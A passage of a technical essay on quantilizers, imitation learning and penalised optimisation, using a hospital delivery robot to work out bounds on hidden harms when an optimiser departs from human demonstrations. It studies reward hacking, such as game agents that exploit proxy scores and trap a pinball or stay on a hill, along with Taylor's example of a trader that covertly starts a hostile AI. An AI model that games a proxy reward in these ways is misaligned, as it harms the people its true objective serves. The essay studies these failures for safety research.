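The hospital can find the best q by admitting routes one at a time, fastest first. Admitting a route averages its explicit reward into the guarantee, so this raises the guarantee only if that reward is higher than the guarantee so far. Route C alone gives a guarantee of 0. Route B has an explicit reward of 2, so admitting it raises the guarantee to 1.6. Route A has an explicit reward of only 1, so the robot should leave it out.

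The robot should always take C if k is below 0.3, use q = 0.5 if k is between 0.3 and 0.8, and imitate the porter if k is above 0.8. Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* describes the same pattern in general terms. If the explicit reward is the same for all actions, departing from the demonstrated actions risks a hidden loss without increasing the explicit reward, so imitation is best. If k is zero, no action in the support has a hidden loss, so the system can safely pick the best of them. With a continuum of actions and any positive k, pure optimisation is almost never best, because the worst hidden loss grows without limit as q shrinks.

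The result requires randomising. A robot that always takes route B avoids the route through intensive care, but its density ratio on B is 2.5 and its guarantee is only 2 − 1.25 = 0.75.

### A small allowance for hidden benefits

Carey's Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to implicit rewards with an upper limit c above zero. The proof subtracts c from every implicit reward. The shifted rewards are never positive, and their average under the demonstrator is at least −(k + c), so the earlier argument applies with k + c in place of k. Adding c back at the end gives

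$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q_q}[\,U(a)+I(a)\,]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q_q}[\,U(a)\,]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

The last term is the loss from not knowing where the benefits are. It is zero for imitation and grows with c for every smaller q. As c goes to infinity, we recover Theorem 10.

In the hospital example with q = 0.5, the quantilizer's guarantee is 1.6 − c, so imitation beats it once c exceeds 0.3. One point is one minute, so a possible hidden benefit of just 18 seconds per trip is enough to remove the quantilizer's advantage.

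The returned blood units on the basement route are such a benefit. If c is 10, the guarantee for q = 0.5 is −8.4. An implicit reward of 10 on A, 0 on B and −55 on C brings the robot to exactly this level, while the porter's average stays at −0.5. A designer who wants to use a quantilizer therefore needs good reason to think the written score leaves out little or nothing good.

### When losses have a floor

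Suppose that hidden benefits can be any size, but no hidden loss exceeds c. For example, nurses might be able to stop the robot with a button, which limits the harm from any single trip. Let c be larger than k, since otherwise this limit alone would make every implicit reward k-adequate and the demonstrations would add nothing.

The adversary wants the rewards to be low, but setting every route to −c would make the porter's average too low. It must raise some routes above this floor by enough to increase her average by at least c − k. The strategy benefits least if the adversary raises the reward for the action that the strategy takes least often relative to how often the demonstrator takes it.

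To make this precise, write I(a) = −c + G(a), where G is never negative and its average under D is at least c − k. Let m be the smallest density ratio on the support of D. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}[\,I(a)\,]\;=\;-c+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}[\,G(a)\,]\;\ge\;-c+m\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[\,G(a)\,]\;\ge\;-c+(c-k)\,m$$

Putting all of G on the most neglected action turns both inequalities into equalities. The guarantee of S is therefore

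$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}[\,U(a)\,]-c+(c-k)\,\min_{a}\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}$$

A strategy whose smallest ratio is m takes every action at least m times as often as the demonstrator. It is therefore a mixture, which imitates with probability m and does something else the rest of the time. For a given m, the best "something else" is the action with the highest explicit reward, which gives a guarantee of

$$m\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[\,U(a)\,]-k\bigr)+(1-m)\,\bigl(\max_a U(a)-c\bigr)$$

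This is linear in m, so it is highest either at m = 1, where the system imitates, or at m = 0, where it optimises. The two bracketed terms are the guarantees in Carey's Theorem 7.

With c = 3, the robot that always takes route C has a guarantee of 5 − 3 = 2, against 1.3 for imitation. An equal mix of imitation and optimisation has a guarantee of 1.65. Imitation is better than optimisation once c exceeds 3.7. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 never takes A, so m is zero and its guarantee is 2.6 − 3 = −0.4, which is worse than pure imitation or pure optimisation.

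Carey's Theorem 8 reaches the right conclusion about the best strategy, but its statement is wrong. It states that for any strategy, some k-adequate implicit reward keeps performance at or below both guarantees. With c = 3, the optimising robot's performance would then be at most 1.3, but Theorem 7 guarantees it at least 2. In the last line of the proof, Carey shows that performance is at most a weighted average of the two guarantees, then wrongly infers that it cannot exceed either. A weighted average of 1.3 and 2 can be 1.65, which is above 1.3. Because a weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two guarantees, the corrected theorem bounds performance only by the larger one.

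### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling, which developers use with language models, is similar to a quantilizer but simpler. The model writes N answers, and the system returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N, so its density ratio to the model's usual output is at most N.

If the reward model's only errors are overestimates, the bound for hidden harms applies, and the loss is at most N times k. The quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same bound and earns at least as much explicit reward. In the hospital example, a robot that draws two of the porter's trips and takes the faster one follows the strategy (0.25, 0.56, 0.19). This strategy guarantees 2.32 − 0.95 = 1.37, which is better than imitation but well below the quantilizer's 1.6.

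*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples. It proposes subtracting a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, so that the adjusted score does not exceed the true quality. If this works, every implicit reward relative to the adjusted score is at least zero (a floor with c = 0), and optimising the adjusted score is the best strategy. It is difficult to ensure that the penalty is large wherever the original score is too high.

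### Three games and a gridworld

Carey compared quantilizers with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on the explicit reward in his versions of Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. To train a quantilizer, he ranked the recorded human runs by explicit reward, kept the top fraction q, and applied behaviour cloning to those runs.

| | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
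| Human runs | 901 | 3,835 | 380 |
| Players | The experimenter | Carey and a student volunteer | Players in a public Atari dataset |
| Explicit reward | Position to the right | Average forward lean | Game score |
| True performance | −1 per time step until the goal | Time upright plus distance | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |
| Possible implicit reward | Unlimited | Unlimited | At most zero |
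| Reinforcement learning method | SARSA | PPO | Rainbow |
| Quantilizers compared with imitation | Somewhat worse | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar | Somewhat worse |

The optimisers failed in all three games. In Mountain Car, the system stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finishing line, because staying there kept earning reward. In Hopper, it leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, it trapped the ball between the bumpers. The quantilizers beat the optimisers in every game, though no theorem guaranteed that they would.

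Compared with imitation, the quantilizers did not perform as the theory predicts, and flaws in training may explain part of this. Explicit reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, as expected, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. A true quantilizer's expected explicit reward never falls as q shrinks, so the trained Video Pinball systems probably did not closely resemble the quantilizers in the theorem.

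A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The top 1% of runs is about 38 runs for Hopper but only about four for pinball. A network that learns pinball from so few games may play badly even if hidden penalties have no effect.

The reporting is also inconsistent. The description of the methods gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01, and the success in Hopper comes from 0.01. Carey counts 1,462 Hopper runs of his own and 2,273 by the volunteer, which add up to 100 fewer than the stated total.

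A smaller experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* isolates the difference from optimisation. An agent moves around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles that each give a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile that appears to give 1 but actually gives 0. Empty tiles give 0.1. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move by trial and error, spent almost all of a million steps on the corrupt tile.

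The quantilising agent got a similar observed reward and a much higher true reward, with much more variation between runs. An agent that picks evenly among four goal tiles and the corrupt one observes an average reward of 0.92 and truly earns 0.72. With only one goal tile, it observes 0.95 on average but truly earns 0.45, and its true reward depends heavily on which of the two tiles it picks. The agent's best threshold varied with the number of goal tiles, which a designer who cannot see the corruption would not know.

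### Decisions that repeat

A quantilizer that limits the density ratio on each decision does not limit it on a sequence of decisions, because the ratios multiply. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

Taylor gives an example with two rounds. In each round the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each round separately with q = 1/8, it always names a number above 0.875. The pairs it can produce fill 1/64 of the square of possible pairs, so its density ratio on those pairs is 64. If it quantilizes the pair as a whole, it chooses among pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the ratio is 8. The separate quantilizer earns 1.875 on average, compared with about 1.67 for the joint one, but its worst-case loss is eight times as high.

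In the hospital, suppose the robot uses q = 0.5 on each of twenty trips a night, and the porter's hidden loss is at most 10 minutes a night. If the hidden losses add up from trip to trip, the robot's worst loss is 20 minutes a night, and its guarantee is 32, compared with 26 for imitation. But if the loss can depend on the pattern of the whole night, the ratio on any plan that avoids route A is 2 to the power 20, and the worst expected loss is more than ten million minutes (about twenty years) per night.

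The robot could instead quantilize whole nights, so that no plan's ratio exceeds 2. This keeps the worst loss at 20 minutes even for losses that depend on patterns, but it gains very little. Fast and slow trips tend to even out over a night, so the best half of the porter's nights average only about 40 points, compared with 36 for all her nights. Subtracting the worst loss leaves a guarantee of about 20, lower than imitation's 26.

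The assumption that losses add up can fail, as Taylor's stock-trading example shows. A program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer happens to record every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software.

Now suppose the trading program sells exactly when the corresponding bit of a hostile AI system's code is 1. This starts the hostile system, which random trading would almost never do. The density ratio for the whole sequence is 2 to the power of one million, but the ratio for each decision is only 2, so under the additive assumption the program would be at most twice as harmful as random trading. Taylor does not think that quantilizing each decision independently would start the hostile system, but the additive assumption would lead us to accept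 a program that did.

If the assumption is reasonable, the calculation becomes practical. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time for a Markov decision process, a multi-step problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The computing time therefore does not grow exponentially with the number of states. The unknown penalty attaches to states and adds up over time, with later steps counting for less.

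The relevant ratio is then how much more often the system visits a state than the demonstrator does. If Z_S and Z_D are the discounted frequencies of visits and R is the explicit reward in each state, the guarantee has the same form as before:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_S}[\,R(s)\,]-k\,\max_s\frac{Z_S(s)}{Z_D(s)}$$

Kosoy calls a policy that maximises this quantity "quantilal". In general, such a policy cannot simply sample from the top fraction of states, because the system cannot move directly to any state and some visiting frequencies are impossible to achieve. It may also have to randomise, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do.

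How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a state. If the state is only the robot's location, the penalty cannot depend on how many times the robot has already disturbed the same patients that night. Adding a count of those disturbances to the state fixes this. But if the state records the entire history, visiting a state is the same as carrying out a whole sequence, and the ratios multiply again.

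### Choosing q and the demonstration distribution

A designer who knew k could calculate the best q, but k is a judgment about effects that nobody wrote down. Suppose the hospital picks q = 0.5 because it believes k is 0.5. If k is really 1, the guarantee is 0.6, while imitation would have given 0.8. If k is really 0.2, the guarantee is 2.2, but always taking route C would have given 3. In some tasks no value of q helps, because every action that scores well is also harmful.

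One proposed alternative keeps all actions whose score is within some percentage of the best. This avoids filling the selection with mediocre actions, but it no longer limits the density ratio. In the hospital, only route C is within 20% of the highest score, so the robot would take it every time.

Another objection is that a safe q allows very little optimisation. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 is roughly as capable as a perfect optimiser that must describe its plan in ten bits, about the information in two letters of the alphabet. Anyone who doubts that such a restricted optimiser could do anything useful should also doubt that the quantilizer could. The reply is that ten bits of optimisation on top of competent human behaviour can be worth having when the task needs only a modest improvement. If the task needs a plan that people would come up with once in a trillion attempts, the bound allows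 hidden losses up to a trillion times the demonstrator's.

It is also unclear what D is. The porter may choose a route one morning because she knows that a lift is broken. A model given all her information would predict her choice with near certainty, so D would put almost all its probability on one action and a quantilizer would have almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect missing information more than her behaviour. The distribution may include actions she would never take, in which case her record gives no reason to believe that it is k-adequate.

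One possible answer is that people often fail to take a good action only because they did not think of it. D could then represent the plans a person might have made if they had started from slightly different thoughts. This makes the spread meaningful, but nobody can infer such a distribution from a record of trips.

Even genuine human behaviour can have a large k. In the discussion of *When to use quantilization*, a school hires at random from the teachers whose pupils' test scores exceed some threshold. This works if the pool contains only a limited amount of "counterfeit performance", such as teaching to the test. If all the teachers exploit the tests as far as they can, nothing limits the counterfeit performance. Demonstrations by people pursuing the explicit reward are therefore less trustworthy than demonstrations by someone who ignores it.

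MIRI's announcement addresses a different worry, that a system designed to accept good enough results might build a maximiser to get them. A quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unusual under the base distribution D. That is reassuring for a robot whose D comes from a hospital porter's demonstrations, but it would be less so if the demonstrators were software engineers who often write optimisation programs, because delegating would then be an ordinary action with a high score.

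### Losing the demonstrator's rare benefits

Suppose that once in a thousand trips the porter stops to help a patient who has collapsed, and that this is worth 1,000 points. These trips are slow, so a robot that ranks trips by speed and keeps the top half will drop them. The rescues add one point per trip to her average. If her other trips have hidden losses averaging 0.5, her true performance is about 1.8 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.3.

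The hospital can protect the robot's guarantee by measuring only the harms in the porter's trips. If the harms average at most 0.5, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 still has a guarantee of about 1.6, however large the benefits are. But this is less than the 2.3 the porter achieves, so the robot can meet its guarantee and still be a poor replacement for her.

The guarantee is weaker if the hospital knows only the net figure. If the average implicit reward is at least −0.5 and includes one point from rescues, harms could average as much as 1.5. The quantilizer could double those harms and lose the rescues, which would lower its guarantee to about −0.4.

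*When to use quantilization* recommends quantilizers only if the system does not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that nobody has noticed. The task must also need only a small improvement on the demonstrator, the explicit reward and the demonstrations must together cover everything important, and the explicit reward must rise steeply enough to justify leaving imitation. In that post, Carey leaves open whether any realistic and important task meets these conditions. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

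## Which limits on the implicit reward bound the cost of deviation

A designer who can rule out large hidden gains or large hidden losses gets a guarantee from that alone. Other limits on the implicit reward also work, and each one goes with its own measure of the distance between a strategy S and the demonstrator's D. The derivations all start from one identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}[\,I(a)\,]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[\,I(a)\,]+\sum_a\bigl(S(a)-D(a)\bigr)\,I(a)$$

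k-adequacy keeps the first term at or above −k. The second term is the effect of departing from the demonstrations. Because the differences S(a) − D(a) add up to zero, adding a constant to every implicit reward leaves this term unchanged, so only differences between routes matter. For the bold robot, with S = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the second term is 0.1 × (I(C) − I(A)).

### Limits on size

If the implicit rewards of any two routes differ by at most R, moving a trip from one route to another adds at most R to the loss on that trip. The share of trips the robot moves is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |S(a) − D(a)| over all actions. The average extra loss is therefore at most R times this distance, or 0.1R for the bold robot.

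Now suppose instead that the implicit reward has a standard deviation of at most σ under D. The second term is the covariance, under D, between the density ratio and the implicit reward. A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the extra loss is at most σ times the standard deviation of the density ratio. The variance of the density ratio is the chi-squared divergence:

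$$\chi^2(S\,\|\,D)=\sum_a\frac{(S(a)-D(a))^2}{D(a)}$$

For the bold robot this is 0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.12, so the extra loss is at most √0.12 × σ, or 0.346σ.

A third assumption concerns the tails, meaning how quickly large losses become rare. Let X be the amount by which the implicit reward falls short of its average under D. X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every positive λ, the average of exp(λX) under D is at most exp(λ²σ²/2), as it would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality links such exponential averages to the KL divergence, the average under S of the logarithm of the density ratio:

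$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{S}[X]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[e^{\lambda X}\bigr]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D)+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by λ and minimizing the right-hand side over λ shows that the extra loss is at most σ√(2 KL). The bold robot's KL divergence is 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 2 ≈ 0.049, so its extra loss is at most 0.314σ.

| Strategy on A, B, C | Multiple of R (range) | Multiple of σ (standard deviation) | Multiple of σ (light tails) |
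|---|---|---|---|
| Timid: 0.49, 0.4, 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Bold: 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.314 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5: 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Always C: 0, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.15 |

For the quantilizer, the light-tail bound is larger than the standard-deviation bound, even though light tails are the stronger assumption. A sub-Gaussian loss with parameter σ also has a standard deviation of at most σ, so both bounds apply and the hospital can use the smaller one.

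The same inequalities show that a departure improves the guarantee only if the hidden effects vary less than the score does. They apply to the robot's gain in explicit reward because that gain is also a sum of S(a) − D(a) times a function, U. Since U ranges from 1 to 5, the gain is at most 4 times the total variation distance, so no strategy has a better guarantee than imitation if R is 4 or more. If the limit is on the standard deviation instead, the threshold is the standard deviation of U under the porter's trips, about 1.17.

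These assumptions differ most in how large a loss they allow for rare actions, such as a route that the porter takes once in a million trips. If the implicit reward has a range of R, the reward for that route can be R below that of the other routes. With light tails, it can be about 5.3σ below the average, and with a standard deviation of σ, about 1,000σ below. If the hidden effects are all harms and average at most k, the loss on that route can be a million times k.

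If the robot enters the operating theatre, which the porter never does, the chi-squared and KL divergences are infinite and give no bound. Limiting the range of the implicit reward to R still gives one, provided the limit also applies in the theatre. A robot that goes there once in a thousand trips loses at most an extra R/1000 per trip.

### No limit at all

If I can be any function, the adversary can make the second term arbitrarily negative whenever S differs from D, which restates Theorem 10. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives a closely related result for tasks of many steps, where inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) and a policy is then trained on it. If the cost can be any function and nothing penalises extreme ones, the trained policy visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator.

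Adding a penalty on extreme cost functions relaxes the match. Ho and Ermon proved that the policy then minimises a distance from the demonstrator's visiting frequencies, apart from a term that rewards randomness, and that the penalty determines the distance. The mathematical operation that turns one into the other is the convex conjugate. For a penalty ψ on cost functions c, it is

$$\psi^*(\rho_S-\rho_D)\;=\;\sup_c\Bigl[\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\rho_S(s,a)-\rho_D(s,a)\bigr)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Bigr]$$

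where ρ_S and ρ_D are the visiting frequencies. This is the worst extra cost of the departure, less the penalty on the cost function that produces it. If ψ is zero for cost functions with a range of at most R and infinite for all others, the formula gives R times the total variation distance. The penalty that leads to the chi-squared bound is zero when the standard deviation is at most σ and infinite otherwise.

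### Limits on form

The hospital may know which kinds of effects matter but not how much. Suppose the only hidden effect is disturbance to wards. Route A passes through no wards, B through one and C through two, and the implicit reward is an unknown weight w times the number of wards. The porter passes through 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 wards per trip on average.

A robot with S = (0.7, 0, 0.3) passes through an average of 0.6 wards per trip, as the porter does, so its expected implicit reward equals hers for every w. Yet it never takes B and goes through intensive care three times as often as she does. Its expected explicit reward is 2.2, so with k = 0.5 its guarantee is 1.7, compared with 1.3 for imitation.

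Features are properties of actions, such as the number of wards. If the implicit reward is a weighted sum of known features, a strategy that matches the demonstrator's average of each feature has the same expected implicit reward as the demonstrator. If the match is inexact, the loss is at most the sum of each weight's absolute value times the gap in that feature's average, so limits on the weights matter only in this case.

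*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the system no explicit reward. It assumes that the whole reward is a weighted sum of features between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If the learned policy's feature averages are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its performance is also within ε of the demonstrator's. The way this distance is measured depends on the limit on the weights. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) limit each weight separately to at most 1, so the gaps between the feature averages must add up to at most ε.

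Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to do well under those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. It can then mix the policies, drawing one at random at the start of each episode, to bring the feature averages close to the demonstrator's. The final weights need not be the true ones, because the guarantee depends only on how closely the feature averages match.

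The number of demonstrations that suffices depends on the number of features, not on the number of states. For d features, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, it is

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2d}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later steps and is zero for a single hospital trip. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 740 of the porter's trips are enough for one feature and about 12,000 for ten.

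### Policies against adversaries

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's procedure is in effect a game between two players. The first chooses a policy, and the second looks for a reward function that separates the policy from the demonstrator. Several later methods keep this structure but change which reward functions the second player can use.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) limits the implicit reward by fixing the signs of its weights. In Ho and Ermon's account of the method, the cost weights are all zero or positive and add up to 1, so the worst case always puts all the weight on a single feature. This allows the learner to do better than the demonstrator.

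Suppose the hospital wants to minimize both the number of wards a trip passes through and the minutes it takes. The porter averages 0.6 wards and 8.2 minutes per trip. A robot that takes A on three trips in four and C on the fourth averages 0.5 wards and 8.0 minutes, so it does better than she does, whatever weights the hospital gives the two. If the hospital did not know whether passing through a ward was good or bad, the robot might do worse than the porter by passing through fewer.

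Ho and Ermon developed generative adversarial imitation learning to avoid choosing features by hand. A neural network, the adversary, is trained to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, while the policy is trained to make them harder to distinguish. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the method as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of visiting frequencies, again with a term that rewards randomness. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences of S and D from their midpoint. In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated physical control tasks, the method outperformed its competitors by a wide margin.

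A small Jensen–Shannon divergence is a weaker safeguard than a small KL or chi-squared divergence. It implies a small total variation distance, so it protects against rewards with a limited range, but it stays finite even when the policy puts probability outside the support of D. A robot that otherwise copies the porter but enters the operating theatre once in a thousand trips has a divergence of about 0.0003, and its loss there can be arbitrarily large if I is unbounded.

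The most general account is by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*. They let the adversary choose from any class of functions that contains the true reward. If the learner matches the demonstrator's average of every function in the class, it must perform equally well. They also showed how an imperfect match adds up over a task of T steps, when rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step:

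| What the learner can use | Growth of the worst shortfall, for an error of ε in the game |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations and its own trial runs | εT |
| Demonstrations only | εT² |
| Its own trial runs and a demonstrator who answers questions | εHT |

H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake. Without trial runs, the learner has data only from situations the demonstrator encountered. One mistake may lead the learner into an unfamiliar situation, where it may keep making mistakes until the end, which is why T appears squared. With trial runs, the adversary can detect and count those later mistakes. For twenty trips and an ε of 0.01, the first bound in Swamy and colleagues' proof is 0.4.

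Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, list seven methods that combine these games with a reward for randomness, and observe that training two opponents together can be unstable and sensitive to settings. The learner may also be unable to match the demonstrator. In an example from Arbital, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning system cannot do. The adversary learns to identify the human by the stars, so the system puts its effort into trying to collect them and neglects the score, which it could have matched. Arbital suggests that in that case the human should stop collecting stars.

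### A missing feature

Ho and Ermon warn that performing well against every function in a class guarantees nothing if the true cost function lies outside it. Suppose the hospital matches wards but overlooks infection, which only trips through intensive care can spread. Let the implicit reward be v/6 for each ward, because nurses hand over urgent samples there, and −v for each trip through intensive care:

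| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0 | v/6 | −2v/3 | |
| Porter (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0 | v/15 | −v/15 | 0 |
| Robot (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | −v/5 | −v/5 |

The robot matches the porter's 0.6 wards exactly. Her average implicit reward is zero, so her demonstrations are adequate for any k, but the robot's loss grows without limit as v increases. Overlooking a single feature is enough for the result of Theorem 10 to hold again.

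If the hospital adds infection to its list, the robot has to take C as often as the porter does. To match the number of wards, it then has to take B as often as she does, and therefore A as well, so it imitates her exactly. With only three routes, matching two independent features fixes how often the robot takes each one. In a task with thousands of actions, a short list of features leaves much more room to improve on the demonstrator, but also more room to do worse on something the list omits.

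The problem is less severe if the omitted part of the reward is limited. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the features explain the reward to within e in every state, the loss grows only in proportion to e. In the hospital, the error lies between −e and e, a range of 2e. The robot with S = (0.7, 0, 0.3) has a total variation distance of 0.4 from the porter, so its extra loss is at most 0.4 × 2e = 0.8e. To use this bound, the designer needs both a good list of features and a limit on the size of the reward they omit.

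The learner cannot observe some of the features on the list. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) notes that the matching game cannot be solved directly when part of the situation is hidden, because the learner cannot evaluate functions that depend on the hidden part. If the porter avoids a ward when a patient there is asleep, a robot that cannot tell who is asleep may visit as many wards as she does and still wake more people.

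### Penalties as protection against an adversary

Many reinforcement learning methods add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often to make training stable. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proved that the best score under such a penalty equals the best score against an adversary who is penalized for changing the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proved a converse, that planning for the worst reward in a given set amounts to adding a penalty determined by that set.

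Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes of reward a given penalty covers. Suppose the robot maximises its expected explicit reward minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the porter. By the inequality used for light tails, its true performance is at least this penalised score for every hidden loss that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\bigl[e^{-\beta I(a)}\bigr]\;\le\;1$$

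With β = 1, the loss on route C can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3 points, whatever benefits the other routes have. But with k = 0.5 and only hidden harms, that loss could be 5. A KL penalty accounts only for losses that grow logarithmically with an action's rarity, which is a serious restriction when rare actions can do great harm.

The reference policy matters as much as the form of the penalty. The common practice of rewarding randomness amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so it penalizes departures from choosing routes at random. Nothing in the porter's record suggests that random choice is safe.

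In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe it, the method assumes that the explicit reward and true performance have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues then found the worst case over all performance functions with that correlation. Let Ũ be the explicit reward rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under D. Measured in standard deviations of true performance, the improvement over the demonstrator is at least

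$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{S}[\tilde U]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(S\,\|\,D)-\mathbb{E}_{S}[\tilde U]^2}$$

By this formula, the bold robot is sure to outperform the porter if r is above 0.14, while the robot that always takes C needs an r above 0.40. The second term disappears if the robot changes each route's frequency in proportion to how far the route's score is above or below the average. In the hospital, S = (0.1, 0.48, 0.42) does this, and it beats the porter under every performance function that correlates positively with the score.

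For example, suppose true performance is 0 on A, 100 on B and −20 on C. The correlation is only about 0.03. The porter averages 38 and this robot 39.6, while always taking C would average −20.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control. It had better worst-case results than the 2025 method, partly because the worst cases came from the same set of rewards that the method trains against. The worst-case figures also leave out runs that went where the reference policy never goes, for which no bound exists. Longer training of the network that estimates density ratios made such visits rarer in some settings.

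A second version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the test used only those features and did worse when the test added others. In the pandemic simulation, the added feature was political cost, which had the same weight as infections. The version that does not assume a known set of features was hardly affected.

Two other papers from 2026 apply robustness to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on a reward estimated from people's judgments. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), an adversary distorts the designer's beliefs about each reward, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the distorted and original beliefs. This lowers the reward for answers whose reward is uncertain. If a reward is equally likely to be 5 or −5, its average is 0,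 but the adjusted value is about −1.2 for β = 10 and −4.3 for β = 1. The paper separates β from the strength of the penalty on the policy, because β reflects doubt about the reward, while the policy penalty keeps the policy close to a reference.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the usual KL penalty "a last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far the policy can move, but training still optimises a faulty reward within that limit. The paper recommends correcting the reward instead. Correction is sensible when designers know something about the reward's errors, though like a penalty, it requires assumptions about them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes knowing when it is safe to optimise an estimated reward as one of the field's most important open problems.

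### Could demonstrations confirm any of these limits?

The porter's records show which routes she took but not what harm or good she did, so they cannot on their own confirm any limit on the implicit reward. To confirm one, the hospital would have to audit some of her trips, for instance by following up patients and tracing infections.

Audits can estimate the average and standard deviation of the hidden effects, but a rare disaster can make both estimates badly wrong. A loss of 1,000σ on one trip in a million is compatible with a standard deviation of σ, and an audit of 10,000 trips has a 99% chance of missing it. The audit is just as likely to miss a loss a hundred times larger, and the hospital's estimate of σ would then be far too small. Light tails are harder to check because the condition involves an exponential average, which depends heavily on the largest losses. Swamy and colleagues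 avoid exponential averages in their method because they are hard to estimate from small samples.

A limit on the range also covers routes that the porter never takes, so audits of her trips can show that the limit is wrong but can't confirm it. The hospital could get such a limit from engineering, for example by capping the robot's speed and weight. These measures limit the damage from a collision but do little to limit the harm from infections.

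Demonstrations are most useful for estimating feature averages, since a few hundred trips may be enough to estimate one. They cannot show that the list of features is complete. If the porter keeps avoiding a fast route that looks harmless on every listed feature, the hospital has reason to suspect that one is missing, but only if it assumes she has a reason for her choice. Her averages also don't determine the signs of the weights, so someone has to know that waking patients is bad.

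The robot that shifts its trips in proportion to the score needs only a positive correlation between score and true performance. Liu and colleagues also need the size of r, but they report that there is no principled way to choose it and search over several values. The sign seems the easiest condition to test, though a rare trip can reverse it. If one trip in ten thousand goes through intensive care and lowers performance by 100,000 points, it reduces the covariance between score and performance by 32, enough to reverse any correlation produced by ordinary differences of a few points. An audit of a thousand trips would miss such a trip nine times out of ten.

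## Optimisers held near demonstrations by a penalty

A quantilizer limits its density ratio directly, whereas developers of language models usually train the system to optimise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically a model trained to predict human text. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) described every leading language model of the time as a product of this method. How well the penalty protects against hidden losses depends first on whether it applies to single actions or to the whole strategy.

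### Scoring actions and penalising strategies

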